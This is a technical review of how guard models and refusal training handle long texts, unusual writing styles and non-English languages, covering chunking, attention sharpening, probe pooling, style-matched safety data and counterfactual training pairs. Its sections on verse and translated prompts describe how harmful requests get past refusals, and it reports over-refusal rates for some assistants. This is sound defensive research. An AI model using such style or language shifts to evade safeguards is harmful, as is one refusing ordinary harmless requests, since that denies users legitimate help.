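Its main cost is false alarms. A safe text passes only if every chunk passes. If the guard wrongly flags each safe chunk with probability p, and errors in different chunks are independent, the probability of flagging a safe text with N chunks is

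1 − (1 − p)^N

A text of 32,768 words splits into 128 chunks of 256 words. With a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, the guard would flag 1 − 0.99^128, or 72%, of safe texts. At 0.1% per chunk, it would flag 12%. To keep the false positive rate for whole texts at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one safe chunk in 12,700. A guard that seems accurate on short prompts can therefore be unusable on chunked documents unless the operator raises its threshold.

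The measured rates rose more slowly than this formula predicts, as the table shows for 256-word chunks and the six guards.

| Length in words | Chunks | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.22% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 20.76% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 27.79% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 39.08% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 45.40% |

If every chunk had the 14.22% false positive rate of the shortest texts, the guards would have flagged almost every safe text at the longest length. But in a long text, only one or two chunks contain the benchmark passage, which may resemble a harmful request, and the rest are encyclopaedia text. If the chunk with the passage keeps the 14.22% rate, the false positive rate for each chunk of pure filler works out to about 2.6% in texts of four chunks and about 0.4% in the longest texts. Independent errors at a constant rate wouldn't produce that difference. A likely explanation is that some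 guards make far more false alarms than others, so as texts get longer, those guards soon flag most of them while the rest still flag few.

Guards may also perform worse on other documents. Before building the texts, Chen and colleagues discarded every piece of filler that any guard in a screening group had flagged. Ordinary documents aren't screened this way, and medical, legal or security texts would probably cause more false alarms.

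Chunking also separates a passage from its context. A quotation from a threatening letter may look harmful without the news report around it, and harmful instructions spread over several chunks may look harmless in each. The benchmark has few or no cases of instructions spread out this way, because each text contains a single labelled passage. It therefore favours chunking, and how well the method detects harm that depends on distant parts of a text remains unknown.

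### Sharpening selected attention heads

The alternative is to leave the text whole and make the guard's attention more selective. *Attention-head sharpening* lowers the softmax temperature in the heads that pick out unsafe passages. In the softmax example, halving the temperature raises the unsafe passage's share of attention in the long text from 1.1% to 7.9%. The operator doesn't need to know where the unsafe passage is, because these heads already give it higher scores.

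*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that lowering the temperature always makes attention less spread out, and proposes adjusting the temperature to how spread out a head's attention is. Mohsenvand tested a much simpler task than harm detection, picking the highest-priority item from a set. A network trained on sets of at most 16 items was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096. With the same trained weights, it was right at least 99.96% of the time when it took the best match instead of a weighted average, so it had learned the right comparison and the averaging caused the errors. Harmfulness is less clear-cut than priority, so guards can't be expected to recover as completely.

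Chen and colleagues sharpened only the most selective 1%, 5% or 10% of heads, using temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7, to avoid strengthening the many heads that mostly attend to formatting tokens. At 32,768 words, the best setting was 10% of heads at a temperature of 0.5, which raised mean F1 from 40.2 to 56.2. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads raised it only to 48.6. At 256 words, that lower temperature reduced F1 from 82.7 to 79.0, probably because an extremely sharp head can concentrate on the wrong token.

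Sharpening recovers much less than chunking, and it requires access to the guard's internals. Chunking works with any guard that accepts text, including one available only through a provider's interface.

### Choosing a setting by length

Since the best setting depends on the length of the text, Chen and colleagues select it automatically. The procedure is the same for chunking and sharpening:

1. For each guard, they test every setting on development data at each of the eight lengths, separately for prompts and responses. They store the setting with the highest F1 in a table. Making no change is one of the options.
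2. When a new text arrives, the guard first classifies it in the ordinary way. If the verdict is unsafe, it stands.
3. Otherwise, the system looks up the stored setting for that length and runs the guard again with it.

They evaluated this on five test sets. SafetyNIAH, the main benchmark described above, uses separate texts for choosing the settings and for testing them. Qwen3G-long and RShield-long contain long responses. MSJ and NINJA are adversarial sets with only unsafe inputs, so they have no false positive rate. The table gives averages over six guards, in percent. It reports F1 for the first three sets, which contain both safe and unsafe inputs, and unsafe recall for MSJ and NINJA.

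| Test set | Detection, original | Chunked | Sharpened | False positives, original | Chunked | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH | 64.86 | 82.03 | 76.41 | 16.92 | 29.40 | 21.94 |
| Qwen3G-long | 51.82 | 78.47 | 71.41 | 26.33 | 31.53 | 20.44 |
| RShield-long | 53.58 | 76.03 | 68.81 | 24.85 | 23.73 | 15.79 |
| MSJ | 73.59 | 100.00 | 79.84 | – | – | – |
| NINJA | 65.00 | 81.25 | 75.17 | – | – | – |

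The average gain over the five sets was 21.79 points with chunking and 12.56 with sharpening. With other kinds of filler, chunking raised F1 by 24.0 points for chat conversations, 12.1 for code and 16.7 for Chinese, and sharpening raised it by 9 to 12 points.

The benefit of chunking varied widely between guards. It added about 40 points for each of the two Nemotron guards and 1.75 for Qwen3Guard, and made almost no difference to PolyGuard (−0.08). YuFeng-XGuard gained 22.68 points, mostly because its recall on MSJ rose from 10.62% to 100%. Without chunking, 88.1% of its outputs on that set had been unreadable, so chunking helped there mainly by restoring the output format.

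Sharpening lowered the false positive rate on both sets of long responses, even though a second run can't overturn an unsafe verdict from the first. Unreadable outputs seem to explain this too. The researchers counted unreadable outputs on safe texts as false alarms, and a second run can turn these into readable "safe" verdicts. Some of the improvement in F1 therefore comes from repairing the format rather than from detecting more harm.

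Using a single fixed chunking setting instead of the lookup table still raised the average over the five sets from 61.77 to 82.16, compared with 83.56 for the full procedure. An operator who wants a simpler system could therefore use one chunk size for all long texts and lose little performance.

The full procedure adds a moderate amount of compute. With chunking, the guard processes 1.44 times as many tokens as the original for a 256-word input and 2.94 times as many for a 32,768-word input, including the first run. With sharpening, compute rises with input length from 1.48 to 1.76 times the original.

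The effect on safe texts is more serious for most operators, because the benchmark contains more unsafe texts than safe ones and ordinary traffic contains very few. The SafetyNIAH averages imply an unsafe recall of roughly 54% for the original guards, 84% with chunking and 71% with sharpening. Imagine 10,000 long texts, of which 100 are unsafe:

| Method | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts flagged |
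|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 1,675 |
| Chunked | 84 | 2,911 |
| Sharpened | 71 | 2,172 |

Chunking catches about 30 more unsafe texts but raises more than 1,200 additional false alarms. The false positive rate should be lower on ordinary texts, because some of the benchmark's safe passages come from collections of harmless texts that resemble unsafe ones. Still, neither method is ready to block texts automatically at these thresholds. Chunking could work better as a first stage that selects texts for a slower, more accurate check. Chen and colleagues chose each setting to maximise F1, but comparing the methods at a fixed false positive rate would be more useful to operators.

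### Activation probes for long inputs

Activation probes have the same problem when they combine information from many tokens into one score, a step called *pooling*. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and traced the failures to the pooling method.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the mean, so its result depends on the unsafe tokens' share of the text. If each unsafe token scores +5 and each filler token scores −1, the mean for 50 unsafe tokens and 200 filler tokens is (250 − 200)/250 = 0.2, which is on the unsafe side. With the same 50 unsafe tokens and 32,000 filler tokens, the mean is about −0.99, even though the unsafe tokens' scores have not changed.

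An *attention probe* replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean and learns how much each token should count. Its weights come from a softmax, so filler can still dilute the score. Taking the maximum over all tokens avoids dilution, because the highest score in the example remains +5 no matter how much filler surrounds it. But a maximum has the same weakness as chunking, since a longer harmless text has more chances to contain a token with a high score.

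The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It moves a window of ten tokens through the text and computes a weighted average within each window:

score of window t = Σⱼ αⱼ·vⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens that end at position t. The score for the whole text is the highest window score. A single odd token has less influence than it would with a plain maximum over tokens, and text outside the window can't lower the score. The full probe uses ten sets of weights and scores.

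The researchers trained this probe on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested it on requests for cyberattacks combined with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts combined ordinary coding requests with code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far longer than the texts in the guard model tests. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Detector | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
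|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, maximum used at test time | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Selected probe, windows of ten tokens | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.06 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted as a classifier | 55.41 | 0.2 |

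The third row is the clearest evidence that pooling causes the failure. It uses an attention probe trained in the usual way and changes only how the probe combines tokens at test time. The probe then caught every long harmful prompt, so the activations must still have contained a usable signal. It also flagged 44% of the harmless ones, which shows why a maximum over single tokens isn't a practical solution by itself. (The paper introduces the maximum as a remedy for attention probes that flag too many long texts, but in these results the ordinary attention probe flagged none of the harmless ones and missed most of the harmful ones.)

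Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling, but it increased the training cost 22-fold. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to build a special system to load them in parts. Changing the pooling avoids the extra cost because the probe trains only on short prompts.

The selected probe's windows resemble very small chunks. But in chunked detection, the guard processes each chunk without the rest of the text, whereas the probe uses activations that Gemini computed while processing the whole prompt. The activations within a window can therefore reflect anything that came earlier. This should help when a sentence is harmful only in context, although Kramár and colleagues didn't test such cases separately.

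The error rates also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set using short prompts. Under an alternative rule that gave missed attacks less weight, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts but missed 9.96% of long harmful ones. An operator who handles many long coding requests might prefer that setting, since the original rule's rate of 1.23% means about 12 false alarms per thousand harmless prompts.

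Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 26.25% of conversations that become harmful over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 13.51%. The training data contained only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help. The harm may also depend on how the turns relate to each other, in which case there may be no single ten-token window with a high score.

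## Detection across writing styles and languages

Even a short text can get past a detector if safety training barely covered its style or language. A language model learns to process verse, legal documents, slang and dozens of languages from a huge body of text in its first stage of training. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in plain English prose. If those examples include no verse, refusal training doesn't penalise the model for answering harmful requests written in verse. The model may therefore understand and answer a harmful request in an unusual style or language that it would refuse in plain English. Researchers call this *mismatched generalisation*.

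### Three possible causes

When an assistant answers a harmful request in an unusual style, the cause could be any of these:

- *The model doesn't recognise the form.* It fails to process the text as a poem that contains a request. More exposure to the form should then help.
- *The expected words are absent.* Refusal depends on surface cues such as alarming verbs, which the text lacks. The model would need training that ties refusal to meaning.
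- *The model registers the harm but doesn't refuse.* As with some jailbreaks, its hidden states reflect a harmful request, but the refusal signal stays weak. The link between the two needs strengthening.

### Attention patterns in verse and prose

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) compared how Qwen3-14B, an open model, responded to 1,197 harmful prompts in prose and 1,200 versions in verse. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the verse ones.

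To see how the model processed the two forms, the researchers recorded the attention from the first 50 tokens of each answer back to the prompt. They averaged it for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as punctuation, figurative language and harmful content. They then trained linear classifiers on the resulting 72 numbers per prompt.

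| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, prose prompts | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, verse prompts | 65.8% | 0.722 |

About 53% of the answers to prompts written in verse were safe, so a classifier that always predicted "safe" would be right about 53% of the time. More complex classifiers did no better.

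Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises verse and that something else causes the failure. But the verse prompts were 3.3 times longer on average, and length alone could produce much of the first result. A longer prompt spreads attention over more tokens, so the average per token tends to fall. The researchers averaged over tokens to keep larger groups from dominating, but this doesn't remove the effect of length. A classifier that used only the number of tokens would have been a useful control. The model's answers are better evidence against the first explanation, because a model that couldn't interpret the verse would rarely have given harmful answers to it.

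In a separate experiment, explicit harmful vocabulary affected the answers more consistently than any single feature of verse did. This favours the explanation based on missing words, although changing the vocabulary can also make a request's purpose less clear. Each test used only 30 pairs of prompts, and changing one feature altered the safety label in about 16% of cases. Five changes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%, so the experiment can't reliably rank the features.

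The study doesn't test whether the model detected the harm, because all the prompts were harmful and the classifiers predicted whether the answer was safe. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal scores would be a more direct measure. If verse lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high, the third explanation would fit best. The comparison would also need harmless poems, in case verse shifts both scores regardless of content.

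Sorokoletova and colleagues measured the answers of a single model with its reasoning mode switched off. A guard model is trained on different data and could do better or worse on the same verse.

### Style-matched safety data

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusal of requests in a particular style. If a model is trained on many harmless requests for poems and always answers them, a request for a poem can become a cue to answer. This is the reverse of a refusal trigger, which links harmless content to refusing.

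*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 assistants on 2,134 harmful requests, in full and then cut down to a phrase naming the harmful act. The full requests produced more harmful answers from 32 of the assistants. The paper attributes this to the style of the requests, but the shortened versions are also less clear. For example, "How can I kill a person?" became "Kill a person", which doesn't ask for anything in particular.

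The fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence because the researchers chose the style themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for a list or a poem. Harmful answers increased most when the harmful test requests asked for the same format. They also increased when the requests asked for a list in different words, so the model had learned more than an exact phrase. Mixing in harmless instructions without the style largely prevented the increase.

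The repair, SafeStyle, mixes 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into 10,000 harmless training instructions, and words the requests in the same style as the instructions. The table shows the results of fine-tuning on requests for poems, as changes in percentage points from the model before fine-tuning. The win rate is the length-corrected share of harmless poem requests for which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to its own.

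| Model | Harmful answers, no safety data | Ordinary safety data | Matched safety data | Win rate, no safety data | Ordinary safety data | Matched safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 | +11.4 | +12.1 | +13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +16.8 | +16.9 | +16.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +10.4 | +8.9 |

Only the matched examples kept all three models as safe as they had been before. On harmless poems, Gemma lost only about two points of its improvement, and the other two models lost almost nothing or did better. The largest loss in creative writing was for Qwen on requests for Shakespearean English, where the win rate rose by 6.5 points instead of 12.2. Ordinary safety data reduced that gain just as much, so the matching wasn't responsible. More matched data made the Llama model even safer but lowered its win rate.

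A win rate doesn't count refusals separately. A refused request for a poem would presumably lose the comparison, so a large rise in over-refusal should have lowered the win rate, but a small one could go unnoticed. The experiment also used plain requests for an answer in a certain style, so SafeStyle may not help with prompts written in verse, which Sorokoletova and colleagues studied.

Guard models also need training data in which harmless text is as varied in style as harmful text. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, unusual formatting or an aggressive tone can cause false alarms on ordinary messages. Its developers applied the same format changes to harmful and harmless examples so that the format wouldn't predict the label.

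### Restating a text in plain prose

Another option is to change the detector's input instead of the detector. A language model first restates the text in plain prose, and the detector then classifies the restatement. Translating a message into English before classifying it applies the same idea to other languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), a study of guards for assistants that use tools, suggests this as a possible remedy but does not test it.

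The evidence on how well restating might work is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *How I Aligned Your Model* that safety-trained models often refuse to translate or paraphrase harmful text. A model that complies may soften the request until it is no longer harmful. HaloGuard's developers used a second model to check for such softening when they translated their training data, but in a trial with Amharic, the second model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate.

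Restatement could also cause false alarms on harmless creative writing. A plain summary of a poem about a murder may keep the killing but lose the signs that it is fiction. An operator could run the guard on both the original and the summary and flag the text if either looks unsafe, but that adds false alarms, as checking a text in chunks does. A proper test would use both harmful and harmless poems and compare the share of harmful poems the guard catches with and without restatement, at the same false positive rate.

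### Why refusals vary between languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers in different languages. They tested 16 assistants from five companies, most of them at four levels of output randomness, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered 315 prompts from MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests, ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

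The analysis uses *item response theory*, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the assistant is the student and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ( α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)] )

The function σ converts the result to a probability, as it does for a logit margin. θ is the assistant's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any further difficulty of this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer assistants from less safe ones.

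For an assistant with θ = 2 and a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82%, since δ, γ and τ are zero by definition in English. In a language with δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2, the probability falls to 73%. If the prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, the probability falls to 27%, a drop that an average over all prompts would hide.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok (xAI) and DeepSeek configuration, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Configurations of the same assistant behave alike, so the 61 are not fully independent, but the share was similar when counting one configuration per assistant (6 of 16). Failure to understand the prompt doesn't explain why Grok was safer outside English, since only about 2% of its replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed that it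 had not understood the language.

The researchers then looked for what might explain τ:

- *Translation quality.* Better translations had slightly lower values of τ, but quality explained only about 1% of the variation. It mattered more in extreme cases. One prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming a car, which makes it a faulty test question.
- *Ambiguity.* GPT-5.2 rated how harmful each English prompt looked from its wording alone, from 1 (obviously harmful) to 5 (apparently harmless). The ratings had no significant correlation with τ. They did show that 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts looked mostly harmless.
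- *Culture.* Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI. How often they would find one in prompts with ordinary values is unknown.

The result on ambiguity is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.2 rated only the English version of each prompt. Each translation was given the same rating as the original, so the ratings can't show whether a translation looks less alarming. If ambiguous wording affects all languages equally, the analysis also assigns that effect to β, not τ.

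The 1% refers only to differences in τ, so these findings don't show how much of the total loss of safety comes from language, translation or ambiguity. Language and type of harm together explained about another 8% of the variation, and most of the variation was specific to individual prompts.

Neuwinger and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern in open assistants. They translated 200 harmful requests into about 60 languages and made localised versions that refer to local groups, events or institutions. They also wrote harmless prompts with the same sentence structure. For five of the assistants, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests each complied with and the percentage of harmless prompts each refused.

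| Assistant | English original | Translated | Localised | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Olmo looks perfectly safe in English but not in translation, whereas Llama is least safe in English. GPT-OSS complied with almost no harmful prompts, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. That refusal rate may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

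Seven of the eight assistants that Neuwinger and colleagues tested complied less often, on average, with localised prompts than with translated ones. The localised set is smaller and more selective, so the two averages don't cover the same requests. The researchers say that localised prompts expose failures that translation misses, and this may be true of particular requests.

### Guard models in other languages

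Guard models can flag too little or too much outside English. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that about 95% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged in two multilingual collections were unsafe, but it caught only 58% of the unsafe prompts in one collection and 29% in the other. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, the guards that flagged too little all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open models with 17 to 30 billion tended to flag too much. Neither problem appeared in English tests. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that guards scored highest in English and did worse in African languages with little training text.

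Training on translated examples is the obvious remedy, but it can create a new shortcut if only the harmful examples are translated. In HaloGuard's first training set, only the harmful half of the data was translated, so nearly all the text in non-Latin scripts was harmful, and the guard learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The corrected training set includes translations of both each harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart, in 46 languages.

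Translation models tend to turn slang into formal prose, so the guard can learn to use formality as a cue too. To prevent this, the developers had the translator identify the tone of each prompt and then preserve it. Adding many languages also changed the balance of labels. In one version, 24.9% of the translated examples were harmful, compared with 42.8% of the English ones, and the guard began to miss more harmful prompts in English.

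The same company later built *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard for responses, and trained it on extra examples based on its failures on a benchmark of 29,053 responses in 17 languages. On that benchmark, missed harmful responses fell from 1,531 to 360 and false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482. By those counts, recall on harmful responses rose from about 68% to 93%. The gain on unfamiliar text is probably smaller, because the extra examples targeted failures on the same benchmark. Even after the extra training, the guard missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

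Collecting data in every language is expensive. *CREST* (2025) proposes grouping 100 languages by similarity and training on only 13 widely used ones, with at least one from each group. A fair test of this approach would report recall on unsafe content and the false positive rate separately for each language left out of training, since an average could hide a result like the one for Hindi.

Training a guard directly on the languages it will serve can make the gap very small. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard for Indian languages, had an average F1 across ten languages about one point below its English score, for both prompts and responses. It was worse at detecting harm that depends on local culture, with an F1 on responses of 82.5 for culture-specific cases and 86.9 for general ones. Translated English data contains few culture-specific cases, so closing this second gap probably requires examples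 written by people who know the culture, like the prompts that native speakers contributed to SEA-SafeguardBench.

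## Training classifiers to judge the whole text

Guard models are usually trained to give the correct verdict, regardless of which part of the text they use to reach it. Adding examples in a new style or language can remove one shortcut, but the model can still learn others. Developers have therefore tried to make models use the whole text. Some pair harmful examples with harmless ones that use similar words. Others score how well each label explains the text, or train the model to reason before giving a verdict.

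### How counterfactual pairs remove a word's predictive value

Counterfactual pairs are useful for training classifiers as well as testing them. In this invented training set, each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that has the same sensitive words and sentence form.

| Training prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Write malware that steals bank passwords. | Harmful |
| Write a summary of the law on malware that steals bank passwords. | Harmless |
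| How do I forge a doctor's signature? | Harmful |
| How do pharmacists notice attempts to forge a doctor's signature? | Harmless |

"Malware", "forge", "Write" and "How" each appear once in a harmful prompt and once in a harmless one. Half of the prompts with "malware" are harmful, and so are half of all prompts, so the word's local mutual information with the harmful label is 0.25 × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. If the harmless prompts had asked for a poem about spring and a bread recipe, every prompt with "malware" would have been harmful, and the value would have been 0.25 × ln(1/0.5), or about 0.17. With the twins included, a detector that relies only on "malware" must misclassify one of the first two prompts, so the loss penalises the shortcut.

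*HaloGuard 1.0* builds a whole training set this way. It describes a guard that checks only prompts, in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its approach follows Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which generates training examples from a *constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harm. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.

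A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together, imitating the length and tone of a real user's message. The source pool contains 155,769 harmless twins. Subcategories are matched one to one, but individual prompts may not be, since only 231,231 records in the pool are linked to a partner and pairing every twin would require 311,538.

A guard learns from pairs where the boundary lies within a sensitive topic, but most users never raise such a topic. The developers therefore added ordinary harmless prompts about subjects such as cooking, homework and programming. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the final dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary. The developers also kept each pair, with all its translations and reformatted copies, entirely in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the guard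 might do well on a test prompt only because it had already seen the other prompt in the pair.

### Regularities that the twins can introduce

Pairing makes the shared words equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, but the prompts in a pair must still differ somewhere, and a classifier can learn that difference as a new shortcut. In the table above, "law" and "notice" appear only in harmless prompts, so a classifier could treat them as signs that a prompt is harmless.

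HaloGuard's developers wrote the harmless twins from nine fixed angles, such as legal, historical, statistical and journalistic. The specification for each twin also names four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. If harmful prompts seldom mention such things, the guard could learn to treat prompts that cite statutes as safe. This shortcut would replace one that causes false alarms, and it would lead the guard to miss harmful prompts that cite statutes.

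The developers anticipated part of this problem and add the same framings and formats to both twins. But most records in the source pool are plain prompts without these additions, and the developers designed the nine angles for the harmless side.

*HaloGuard 1.0* cites a 2020 precedent in which Kaushik and colleagues edited texts just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions, and vice versa, so the edited texts evidently have regularities of their own.

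The paper reports no test for remaining word differences between the twins, but researchers could run a simple one. They could train a word-count classifier, like the one Tsatsos used as a control for probes, on some of the pairs and test it on others. If the words no longer revealed the label, the classifier would be right about half the time. A much higher score would show that the twins still differ in their words, and the classifier's largest weights would show which words to balance next.

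### HaloGuard's benchmark results

The table gives F1 on prompts for both versions of HaloGuard and for the best other guard on each benchmark. The second column shows whether HaloGuard's developers list other prompts from the same source in their training data. They used only the published training portions of these sources.

| Benchmark | Source used in training | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best other guard |
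|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | Yes | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | Yes | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | No | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardMix, test | Yes | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |

The smaller version averages 90.9 and the larger one 92.1, while the best competitor, a 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, averages 87.0. These averages are impressive for such small models, but the largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, which both contributed training material. Of the three sources that did not, only OpenAI Moderation separates the guards much, because several guards score close to 100 on the other two.

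The results also don't show how much the pairs contributed, because the developers trained no version without them. The improvement could have come from the amount of data, the ordinary harmless prompts or the imitation of real messages. A controlled experiment would replace the harmless prompt in each pair with one on an unrelated topic and keep everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from assistants, where trigger-matched examples reduced over-refusal more than loosely related ones did, but also weakened some correct refusals.

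The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged more harmless prompts on PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. It flagged 22.1% of the harmless English prompts, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks above. The rate was 68.5% for Hindi and 62.7% for Thai, the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages in the set. The developers acknowledge that balancing the labels in every language has only partly stopped the guard from treating a script as a sign of harm.

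The guard missed 0.3% of the harmful English prompts in that set. Because it gave so many false alarms and missed so few harmful prompts, its threshold seems too low for this collection, and an operator might remove many of the false alarms by raising the threshold. The Hindi errors look harder to fix, because the guard also missed 5.8% of the harmful Hindi prompts.

HaloGuard's developers argue that the benchmarks understate its accuracy. They reviewed 1,420 of its errors and judged that 77% of the misses were harmless prompts wrongly labelled harmful, such as a request for a joke about men, but that only 3% of the false alarms were labelling mistakes. With the labels corrected, the smaller version's miss rate falls from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, the reviewers applied HaloGuard's own constitution, so some corrections reflect a difference in policy rather than an annotator's mistake.

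### Scoring a text under each label

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model that Lek and colleagues built, changes what the model has to predict. An ordinary guard reads the text and predicts a label. LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn as given and measures how probable the text would be under it:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −42.0 under "unsafe" and −43.5 under "safe". The score is −42.0 − (−43.5) = 1.5, so the text is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable under "unsafe". The function used for a logit margin converts this score to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, that the text is unsafe.

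This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only one text in 100 is unsafe, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 4%. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless therefore needs a higher threshold, however good the guard is.

Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. LLaDA-Guard uses a *masked diffusion model*, which fills in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. It estimates the log-probabilities in three steps:

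1. It places the label "unsafe" in the input and hides 15% of the tokens in the text it is judging.
2. It computes the log-probability of each hidden token, adds these up, and scales the sum to the length of the whole text. If a text has 20 tokens and the three hidden ones have log-probabilities that add up to −6.3, the estimate is −6.3 × 20/3 = −42.0.
3. It repeats this with the label "safe", and averages over three random choices of hidden tokens for each label.

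To judge a response, the classifier leaves the user's prompt visible and hides only tokens of the response. The prompt helps predict the response, but the prompt's own probability isn't part of the score.

Lek and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. One part of the loss trains the model to score unsafe texts higher than safe ones. Another part trains it to assign a high probability to the text given its correct label, which requires it to predict ordinary words as well as alarming ones.

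This makes shortcuts less likely but doesn't rule them out. If "kill" mostly occurs in harmful training examples, it will be more probable under "unsafe" and will raise the score. But the other words also affect the score. Suppose "kill" adds 1.2 to the score of a question about software, while "Python" and "process" together subtract 2.3. The total is −1.1, a probability of about 0.25, so the guard passes the question. An ordinary guard could also learn to weigh the words this way, but its loss doesn't require it to.

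The guard also scores only part of the text directly, because three selections of 15% cover at most 45% of the tokens. The rest serve only as context in that check. More selections would cover more of the text, and Lek and colleagues found that they make the probabilities more reliable, but each one requires more computation.

### How LLaDA-Guard compares with other guards

The table gives average F1 over six benchmarks from sources outside LLaDA-Guard's training data. *Calibration error* measures how far a guard's confidence is from its accuracy. Lek and colleagues group the predictions by confidence and average the gaps. For example, if a guard is 90% confident about a group of texts and right about 80% of them, the gap for that group is 0.10. The fourth column gives the percentage of harmless prompts with alarming words that each guard let through.

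| Guard | F1 | Calibration error | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.91 | 0.0875 | 87.92 |
| WildGuard | 84.83 | 0.1091 | 77.03 |
| NemoGuard | 83.23 | 0.1263 | 80.31 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 0.1384 | 80.21 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 0.0951 | 94.80 |

LLaDA-Guard's F1 is only negligibly higher than WildGuard's, but it raises fewer false alarms and gives more reliable probabilities. Llama Guard 3 is almost as well calibrated and passes even more harmless prompts, but it detects less harmful content. Some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms probably come from running it in its strict setting. It still ranks texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard across all thresholds.

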